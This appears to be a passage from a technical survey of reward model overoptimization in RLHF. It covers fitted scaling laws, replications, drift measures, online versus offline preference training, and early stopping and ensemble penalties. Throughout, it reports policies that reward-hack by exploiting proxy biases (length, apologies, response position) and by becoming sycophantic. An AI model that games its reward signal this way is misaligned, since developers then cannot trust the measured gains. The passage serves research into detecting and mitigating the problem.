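$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

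Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10 nats.

With either method, the average gold score first rose and later fell as the divergence grew. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

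The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly further movement reduces that gain. This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the earlier sections.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, is zero. This happens at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. For example, if $\alpha$ were 0.5 and $\beta$ were 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, $d^*$ would be $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, which corresponds to about 20 nats.

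| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

Some features of this curve do not depend on the coefficients. At a quarter of the KL divergence that maximizes the gain, the policy has 85% of the maximum gain, so stopping somewhat early loses little of it. The gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the maximizing divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at that peak.

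Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably does not hold for very small changes. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave very differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score at $n = 10$ was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At $n = 100$ it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$ it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

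### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models performed better. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects. In the illustration above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 to 35 nats and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.07.

More comparisons also improved the gold score, though the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. A reward model that guesses at random has an average penalty of 0.693 per comparison. On test data, one pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered this to 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684, and one pass over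 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than a smaller policy and gained less from optimization. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. The comparison covered only two policy sizes, so it could have missed a trend.

Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence, but not its gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

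### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues distinguish between noise in the proxy and a change in the responses it has to score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, the gold reward rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. But it still rises, so this kind of noise cannot explain a fall in the gold reward.

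They attribute the fall mainly to the covariate shift described in the previous section. For example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. If this explanation is right, larger proxies have a lower $\beta$ because they remain accurate further from their training data.

Their formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels could raise the gold score. If developers cover the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each, the predicted score rises by $\beta d \log k$. In the illustration, four rounds would add about 1.2 to the peak of 0.9. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances can be summed across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they expect it to fail when rounds are very short.

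The gold model only approximates human judgment, so these experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The two models may also share errors, since both are language models with similar designs, in which case the measured gap would be too small. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that are. Current models are far more capable than those they tested.

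### Replications and revisions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. They also ran versions with 25% of the labels wrong, because human annotators typically agree with each other in only 60% to 75% of comparisons. The gold score again rose and then fell when they optimized against a single proxy. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.2 prevented the fall but significantly lowered the final gold score.

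The same shape appears in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. It reports that the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results don't show which of these two formulas is better.

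Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap in the original study by asking how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their theoretical model, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. A policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. A policy that moves only $K$ nats from the starting model can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, these limits give

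$$\text{gold gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

For example, with 30,000 comparisons and $p$ at 0.01, the labels can support a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and moving further than about 6.4 nats does not raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit rises to 4.2 standard deviations and the useful distance to 8.7 nats.

To show that this rate is achievable, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that scores each response by its expected reward given the labels. Optimizing such a proxy further cannot lower the expected gold reward, which levels off. A fall therefore requires a proxy that makes worse use of its labels, for instance because it is misspecified.

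They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on $M$ comparisons of responses from a fixed starting policy, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the difference from $\sqrt{\log M}$ was not statistically significant, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the larger proxies better. These results strongly support steeply diminishing returns from additional labels on the starting policy's responses, but the exact rate is less certain.

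Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for a real training run. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to locate each peak, which developers without a gold reward cannot do. They also did not train any policies. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses gives a divergence of 8 nats, far less than Song and colleagues measured in trained summarization models.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning and scored the results with two gold models from different families, with a judge from a third family as a check. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the proxy score had no matching gain in the gold score. A developer who trusted the proxy would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.9. The gold score leveled off but did not collapse.

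In all the studies, the gap between proxy and gold scores widens under optimization, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says it grows according to predictable formulas. The gold score eventually falls in some studies but not in others, and where it peaks depends on the reward model, the data and the optimization method. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues against forcing experiments with different tasks, evaluators and measures into a single law. A developer therefore cannot rely on a curve from someone else's experiment to choose a safe KL divergence.

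### How to measure drift

Ordinary training has no gold reward, so developers must rely on other measures to tell whether the reward model is still a good guide. These measures differ in the resources they require and the kinds of failure they can detect.

| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Both policies' probabilities | How far the policy has moved | Whether the change is good or bad |
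| Signals inside the reward model | A suitable reward model and responses from the starting policy | Responses unlike those of the starting policy | Whether an unusual response is good or bad |
| Distance between reward distributions | Two sets of scores | A shift in the overall pattern of scores | Responses ranked in the wrong order |
| Proxy-gold gap | A gold reward | Proxy gains without real gains | Errors in the gold reward |
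| Reward-model accuracy on fresh samples | New human comparisons of current responses | Wrong rankings near the current policy | Which ranking errors matter most |
| Human win rate | New human comparisons with an earlier policy | Changes in quality as people judge it | Causes, and flaws that labelers overlook |

KL divergence is easy to compute and requires no labels. Gao and colleagues found that it gave clean trends for a single optimization method. It is a poor way to compare methods, though, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain. Rephrasing can raise the divergence without affecting quality, and a small, well-targeted change can affect quality a great deal. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

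Signals inside the reward model can also be used to detect reward hacking without new labels. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a list of numbers, keeping whatever helps predict people's choices and discarding the rest. They then measure how far a response lies from the starting policy's responses, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much those responses vary in each direction. They flag a response if the starting policy would produce one at least as far out less than 1% of the time. They use the share of flagged responses, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, to measure how severe reward hacking has become.

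Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much further out than normal ones. But GPT-4 looked for common kinds of hacking, so these tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones. The method also requires a reward model of this special design. Miao and colleagues did not see the same separation in standard reward models.

A response can be far from the starting policy's usual responses and still be good. In the opening example of the previous section, the starting policy's responses have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true reward peaks at 2. The same 1% rule, applied directly to that trait, flags 28% of responses when the policy is at its best and 92% when its mean reaches 3. If the true reward peaked at 3 instead, the rule would still flag 92% of the best policy's responses.

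*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) looks for overoptimization inside the policy. It describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. It compares the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally while processing text, for groups of eight overoptimized and eight normal responses, and uses the similarities between them to identify overoptimization. Someone first has to establish which responses are overoptimized, so this comparison cannot replace an outside judgment of quality.

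The maximum mean discrepancy, which appears in research on iterated RLHF, is one way to measure the distance between two distributions of reward scores. Comparing proxy scores with gold scores this way still requires a gold reward. Without one, developers can compare the proxy's scores at two points in training, but a shift might reflect either real improvement or overoptimization. Matching distributions can also hide serious errors. If two responses have gold scores of 1 and 0 but proxy scores of 0 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the proxy ranks the responses in the wrong order.

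The gap between the proxy and gold scores is the most direct measure of the problem, provided that the gold reward is reliable and the two scores are on the same scale. The gap can widen without quality falling, because noise alone can make the proxy score rise faster than the gold score, so it is important to check the gold score as well as the gap.

Developers without a gold reward can build a partial substitute from their existing labels. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one reward model and used the other to evaluate the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

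This check can reveal errors specific to one reward model, but not errors that both share. In the previous section's example, both halves of the data would come from around $a = 1$. Two straight-line reward models would both learn a slope of about +2, and their predictions would still agree as the true reward fell. Agreement between two reward models is therefore weak evidence that the policy is still improving.

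To find shared errors, someone has to judge the current policy's responses. New comparisons of these responses measure how often the reward model's rankings still match people's. Accuracy on old test comparisons cannot replace this, because in the same example it would stay high while the reward model misranked nearly all of the later policy's pairs. If the true accuracy is around 70%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 900 new comparisons. Because labelers disagree with each other, even an ideal reward model would fail to match many of their choices.

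*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how closely the proxy matches the true reward on high-quality responses, not on how closely it matches overall. A reward model that rejected every bad response but ranked the best ones at random could have high overall accuracy, yet it would give the policy no useful guidance once most responses were good.

A human win rate is how often people prefer the current policy's responses to those of the starting policy or an earlier checkpoint, so measuring it doesn't require the reward model. If the win rate falls while the proxy score rises, the policy is probably overoptimized. Small changes are expensive to detect, because developers need about 2,200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling a true win rate of 53% from one of 50% at the 5% significance level. Many researchers save money by asking another language model to judge,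 but that model is also a proxy and may share the reward model's errors.

Human judgments can also be wrong in ways that more labels do not fix. Gao and colleagues note that labelers sometimes choose a response that only appears to match what they want, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If people had judged win rate from the same views of the hand, they would have counted this as success.

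## Online and offline preference learning compared

Offline methods such as DPO can start from the same human comparisons as online training against a frozen reward model, but only online training uses new responses from the policy. In most experiments the online policy is better, even though no person has judged any of those responses.

### Why fresh responses can help without fresh labels

When an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning tries a new move in a video game, it receives the true score, which its old data did not contain. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that RLHF lacks this advantage, because its rewards come from a model trained on the same comparisons the offline method uses. If errors in the reward model are the main limit on performance, fresh sampling might add little.

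Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, express the puzzle through the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory according to which processing a dataset cannot increase the information it contains about anything else. A reward model fitted to human comparisons therefore can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and neither can the labels it gives to new responses.

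But the theorem limits only how much information is available, not how much of it a training method uses. Suppose labelers repeatedly rejected answers that contained invented facts. Offline training makes those answers less likely, but it doesn't sample from the policy, so it can't detect when the policy starts to invent facts of another kind. With fresh sampling, the policy writes such an answer, the reward model recognizes the pattern from the old labels and scores it low, and training makes it less likely. Theorems about coverage describe the same advantage, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that it can be exponentially large.

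The benefit lasts only while the reward model is still right about the responses the policy now writes.

### A controlled comparison

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared the two approaches on four public datasets. One contains summaries, two contain conversations labeled for helpfulness or harmlessness, and one contains pairs of chatbot answers from the Chatbot Arena website. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced the human with a gold model. They trained this model, which had 11 billion parameters, on the original human choices and then used it to relabel every pair in the data.

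The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the relabeled pairs. For the online method, a proxy preference model of the same size first trained on those pairs and was then frozen. The online policy generated two responses to each prompt, and the proxy labeled one as preferred. The offline method had more accurate labels because they came directly from the gold model.

The proxy took both responses together as input and tended to favor the one in a particular position. The online policy could easily exploit this bias, so the researchers ran the proxy on each pair in both orders.

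Both policies used the same loss function, identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The loss is zero when training has raised the log odds of writing the chosen response instead of the rejected one by exactly $1/(2\beta)$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the usual setting in this experiment, the target increase is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148.

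Tang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate on 2,048 prompts at many points during training. The opponent was a fixed policy trained online with the gold model as the judge, and the gold model also scored the comparisons. They plotted each win rate against the policy's KL divergence from the starting model to compare policies that had moved equally far from it.

On all four datasets, both methods' win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given divergence. KL divergence is an imperfect measure for comparing methods, but online training also had the higher peak win rate on every dataset, whatever the divergence at which each peak occurred. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. The offline method benefited from more tuning, because its results pooled several learning rates,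 values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online method used one fixed configuration.

### Five possible explanations

An online policy trains on many more responses than a fixed dataset contains. Tang and colleagues tested whether this greater variety explains its advantage. They saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels. Training offline on this record in its original order reproduces the online run, apart from tiny numerical differences. They then shuffled the record and trained a new policy on it. This policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline data, even though shuffling left the responses and labels unchanged.

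Shuffling changed only the order of the pairs. In the original order, the policy trains on each pair when it is likely to write such responses. After shuffling, it may train on two responses that it would almost never write. A little shuffling did no harm, so the match between policy and data need not be exact. Chatbot Arena was an exception, where offline training on the shuffled pairs came close to the online result.

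The researchers also tested whether the offline responses were too poor. They had the final online policy write both responses in every pair, and the gold model labeled them. An offline policy trained on these much better responses improved only slightly on the starting model. In theory, IPO should produce a policy better than the one that wrote the data, but the derivation assumes that the data cover every possible response.

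Further tests with other datasets suggested that a response's similarity to the starting model's output mattered more than its quality. Pairs of responses worked better when at least one came from the starting model, but a larger contrast between the two did not help by itself. The original dataset was hard to improve on, probably because the starting model had been trained on the responses in it and wrote similar ones.

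The proxy might also have been a more accurate classifier than the offline policy, but higher accuracy did not go with better responses. A policy trained with IPO or DPO can act as a classifier by favoring whichever response has gained more probability relative to the starting model. Proxies classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at around 70%. Online policies classified fewer than half of the original pairs correctly and still wrote better responses than offline policies. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

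This is possible because the loss depends only on the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Suppose the starting model writes each of two responses once in 1,000 tries. If training reduces the chosen one to once in 2,000 and the rejected one to once in 300,000, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have risen by a factor of 150 and the IPO target is met. Yet the model now writes the chosen response half as often, and the probability that both responses lost has gone to responses outside the pair. In the experiments, the chosen responses did become less likely, most of all under offline training.

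Tang and colleagues tested whether this kind of contrastive loss caused the gap by switching to a loss that only makes the better response in each pair more likely. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, but on Chatbot Arena the offline policy did about as well or slightly better. Training on the shuffled record with this loss matched online training. The timing of the data therefore seems to matter mainly for contrastive losses, and its variety more for the simpler loss.

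Larger policies did not close the gap either. The researchers tried policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters with the same proxy. On two of three datasets, training on the shuffled record became a much better substitute for online training as the policy grew, but ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. The third dataset, Chatbot Arena, showed no clear trend.

These results are strong evidence that the point in training at which a policy sees a response matters, at least for small models and contrastive losses. They do not show that fresh sampling prevents overoptimization. The online win rate also peaked and then declined, and the proxy's falling accuracy on the online policy's responses during training helps explain why.

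### Ten thousand fresh pairs or a hundred thousand old ones

In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how many old comparisons a fresh one can replace. They trained Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, with DPO on random samples from a pool of 264,000 existing comparisons. For online training, they had the policy trained on 10,000 of these comparisons write five responses to each new prompt, and used a ranking model called Pair-RM to pick the best and worst. GPT-4o then compared each policy's answers to 500 difficult questions with those of GPT-3.5.

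| Training | Chat score | Knowledge and reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| Offline, 10,000 pairs | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| Offline, 100,000 pairs | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| Offline, 10,000 pairs, then 1,000 online | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| Offline, 10,000 pairs, then 5,000 online | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| Offline, 10,000 pairs, then 10,000 online | 14.6 | 55.32 |

On the chat test, 10,000 online pairs had almost the same effect as 90,000 additional offline pairs, but the online pairs had no effect on the test of knowledge and reasoning. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy is unlikely to gain new knowledge from its own responses.

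The source of preferences also differs between the two sides of the comparison. Pair-RM was already trained, so the online policy benefited from whatever data Pair-RM had learned from. The policy also wrote about 50,000 responses to produce those 10,000 pairs. It wrote them all before the online training round began, so the data became less on-policy during the round. With only 500 questions, each chat score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points if every answer counts as a win or a loss. The experiment is good evidence that fresh pairs can be more efficient for chat, but the tenfold figure is very rough.

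### Overoptimization with no reward model to freeze

DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model, because its implicit score, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is still a proxy. The score changes with every training step, while the comparisons meant to keep it accurate stay fixed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on a summarization task. It used policies with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and seven values of $\beta$ for each method. All three methods overoptimized. When $\beta$ allowed the policy to move far from its starting point, performance often peaked after a quarter of the dataset and then declined. The policy had not yet seen any comparison twice, so memorizing repeated examples cannot explain the decline.

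The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. Penalizing length changed the relationship between divergence and win rate but did not prevent the decline, so the policies were not just exploiting a preference for long summaries. As in the experiments of Tang and colleagues, a policy's accuracy at classifying comparisons was a poor predictor of how well it wrote.

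According to the same paper, the problem arises because a policy can fit the comparisons as well as possible and still put most of its probability on a response that nobody has seen, as in Song and colleagues' example with three responses. In an artificial task with a single comparison between two sequences of actions, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

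The KL coefficient $\beta$ protects less against overoptimization than its role in the formula suggests. *Explicit Preference Optimization* shows that when each pair has only one label, as in many public datasets, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss does not depend on the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities grows, so something else, such as early stopping, has to limit the policy. IPO sets a finite target for this gap, which may be why it overoptimized less than DPO in the summarization experiments.

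*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. As the DPO policy moved away from the starting model, its win rate peaked and then fell. Its accuracy at classifying comparisons it had not trained on kept improving, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have seen no reason to stop.

They also trained a policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policy's reward and win rate rose together throughout the range they tested. But at low KL divergence, DPO had the higher win rate. He and colleagues attribute this to DPO learning directly from human choices instead of from a reward model trained to predict them. DPO and GRPO also use different losses, so the comparison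 does not isolate that cause, but it suggests that offline training can be better when the policy needs to change only slightly.

### The case for offline training

Offline training takes less compute because the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training and no reward model has to score them. If a suitable public dataset already exists, using 100,000 old comparisons may cost less than collecting 10,000 new ones.

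Offline learning is also easier to reproduce. Researchers can publish a fixed dataset, and others can test new methods on the same examples. An online policy creates its own data, so a small difference early in training can change all the data it generates later. When Tang and colleagues tried to repeat an online run from its saved record, losing one or two batches of examples, or splitting the same text into different tokens, made the learning curves diverge drastically.

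The evidence on stability is mixed. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a model had to write audio settings in a strict format. Offline DPO often broke the format when the KL penalty was weak. Online GRPO did not, because every malformed answer received a reward of −1. But a simple rule can reliably detect malformed answers, so this reward was much more dependable than one from a learned reward model usually is.

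Better offline objectives may narrow the performance gap. *Explicit Preference Optimization* argues that most studies have compared online training only with DPO and closely related methods, and that other offline methods need not share their weaknesses. It proposes a loss called EXPO. One form of EXPO trains the policy toward a weighted average of the human choice and the starting model's preference. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either response and its preference has a weight of 0.2. The target is then $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the policy should make the chosen response nine times as likely as the rejected one, but no more.

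On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.3% when trained with EXPO, compared with 16.7% for DPO, an offline method. Without the adjustment, the two were almost equal at 14.6%. These results do not include an online method for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues did make that comparison. They relabeled a dataset with a gold reward model and trained policies of 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters with both ordinary DPO and iterative DPO. For iterative DPO, they fitted a preference model to the same data and used it to label fresh responses in three rounds. Iterative DPO performed better at both sizes. The researchers attribute part of its advantage to the separate preference model, which estimated the gold model's preferences more accurately than a DPO policy did.

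Their offline method, DP3O, therefore trains a preference model first, then labels the original pairs with its probabilities. If the preference model estimates that 73% of people would choose A over B, the policy learns from that estimate as well as from the recorded choice, so it does not treat a close decision as certain. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

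This result is hard to reconcile with the shuffling experiment, in which offline training on labels from a separate preference model still lagged on most datasets. Those labels recorded only which response won, and many of the responses came from later policies. DP3O uses probabilities and keeps the original responses, which are closer to what the starting model writes. The use of a separate preference model and when the responses were generated plausibly both contribute to the gap, in proportions that depend on the setup.

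### Does the gap persist in newer models?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared offline training, fully online training and training that falls between them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses written by a separate copy of the model. In offline training, this copy stayed fixed as the starting model. In fully online training, they updated it after every step, and in partly off-policy training, every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

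A frozen reward model, Athene-RM-8B, ranked the chat responses in every version, and a program checked the final answers in mathematics. The chat scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by a version of GPT-4. The mathematics scores are the percentage of correct answers on Math500.

| Training | Steps between updates | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3 | 47.4 |
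| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Partly off-policy DPO | 100 | Unstable | 58.9 |
| Partly off-policy DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| Partly off-policy DPO | 5 | 78.7 | – |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| Online GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 58.1 |

Offline training achieved a little under half of the online gain in chat and a little over half in mathematics. Partly off-policy training achieved nearly all of the online gain. This agrees with the finding that a little shuffling is harmless, and it means developers can generate many responses in parallel between updates. How long they can wait between updates depends on the task. Updating every 100 steps worked well for mathematics but was too unstable for chat.

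Some studies find that old responses are worth keeping. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports better results from combining on-policy and off-policy data in equal parts. *AIR* (2025) paired responses from the starting model with responses from other models. These mixed pairs scored 1.38 points higher than pairs from other models alone and 2.56 points higher than pairs from the starting model alone. Responses from other models can demonstrate something the policy would not have written.

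In other recent experiments, the advantage of online training disappeared or reversed. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used the same reward model for online and offline DPO. Offline DPO improved by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. The paper attributes this to the reward model's biases, which an online policy keeps finding and amplifying but an offline policy encounters only in a fixed set of labels.

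*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to label responses for training a 3-billion-parameter model. Offline training was consistently better because the small model had trouble ranking the larger model's new responses, which resembled its training data much less than the offline responses did.

The gap between online and offline methods therefore persists in some newer models, but not all. Fresh sampling helps when the frozen judge can still rank the policy's current responses, but can do harm otherwise. The controlled comparisons use models much less capable than today's leading systems, so they don't show how large the gap is in those systems.

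### The problem of the model judge

Most of these studies use a model to judge which policy is better, so part of the online advantage may come from a closer fit to that model's preferences. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the gold model both labeled the proxy's training data and determined the win rates. If the gold model slightly overvalued confident wording, the proxy could learn the same bias, and an online policy would have thousands of opportunities to find responses that exploited it. The gold model would then count those responses as wins. Offline policies learn from the same biased labels but cannot search for new responses that exploit the bias.

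Using a different model as the final judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Lanchantin and colleagues trained with Athene and evaluated with GPT-4, but two language models can share a bias toward certain styles. Responses grew longer during online chat training because Athene gave longer responses higher scores. The researchers corrected for length when they selected and evaluated policies, but this correction would not remove any biases they had not identified.

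The mathematics results are the best evidence that the online advantage is real, because a program checked the answers and the online policies still did better. But the same program also supplied the rewards during training. The experiment therefore shows that fresh responses help when they are scored reliably, and a reward model fitted to old human choices may not score them reliably.

Another of their results shows that a model judge can miss a loss of math ability. After online training on chat prompts alone, the policy's score on Math500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0, while its chat scores rose sharply. They did not report a Math500 score for the offline chat policy, so it is unclear whether online training was more harmful or whether any training with that reward model would have lowered the score as much.

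In a more direct test, people would compare responses from online and offline policies without knowing which was which. About 800 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. These judgments would be used only to evaluate the finished policies, so the test would still separate the value of fresh responses from the value of fresh human labels in training.

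## What can be done without new human labels

Developers who can't collect new comparisons can keep the policy where the reward model's scores are still reliable. They can also change the reward during training, using the comparisons they already have or the judgments of other models. Both approaches have improved results in experiments, though nearly all the experiments used a model in place of human judges.

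### Stopping early

The simplest option is to stop training before quality falls. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show how much quality this could preserve. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open language model, to reply to patients as a counselor and, in a separate run, to write short stories. The rewards came from frozen reward models, one trained on clinical psychologists' annotations and the other on people's preferences between stories. To estimate true quality, they used two benchmarks that were not used in training, MindEval for counseling and EQ-Bench for stories.

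The reward models' scores kept rising, but the counseling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and had fallen to 3.37 when training ended at step 200. The story benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but developers would have needed the benchmark to find the peak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists warning signs that developers can check without an outside judge, such as unusual activity in the policy's final layer, but they can't tell from these signs whether the responses are worse.

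A KL penalty has much the same effect as early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, and it can also sacrifice useful gains. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without safeguards, training raised the model's helpfulness score from 44.8 to 79.2, but also raised its rate of sycophancy, in which the model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, from 34.1% to 67.6%. With a KL penalty, sycophancy was lower, at 53.8%, but so was helpfulness, at 70.1.

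### Penalizing uncertain scores

A KL penalty treats all movement away from the original model alike, whether or not the reward model is still accurate. Developers can try to identify unreliable scores with an ensemble, training several reward models separately and comparing their scores for each response. If the scores conflict, at least one of them must be wrong.

Coste and colleagues used two rules to turn such disagreement into caution. Worst-case optimization rewards the policy with the lowest score in the ensemble. Uncertainty-weighted optimization starts from the average score and subtracts a multiple of the variance. For $k$ reward models with scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and average $\bar r$:

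$$R_{\mathrm{worst}} = \min_i r_i \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{uncertain}} = \bar r - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Suppose four reward models give one response scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0, and all four give a second response a 2. The first response has the higher average, 3, but its scores also have a variance of 3. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, its uncertainty-weighted reward is therefore 1.5. Its worst-case reward is 0. The second response gets a reward of 2 under both rules, so both favor it.

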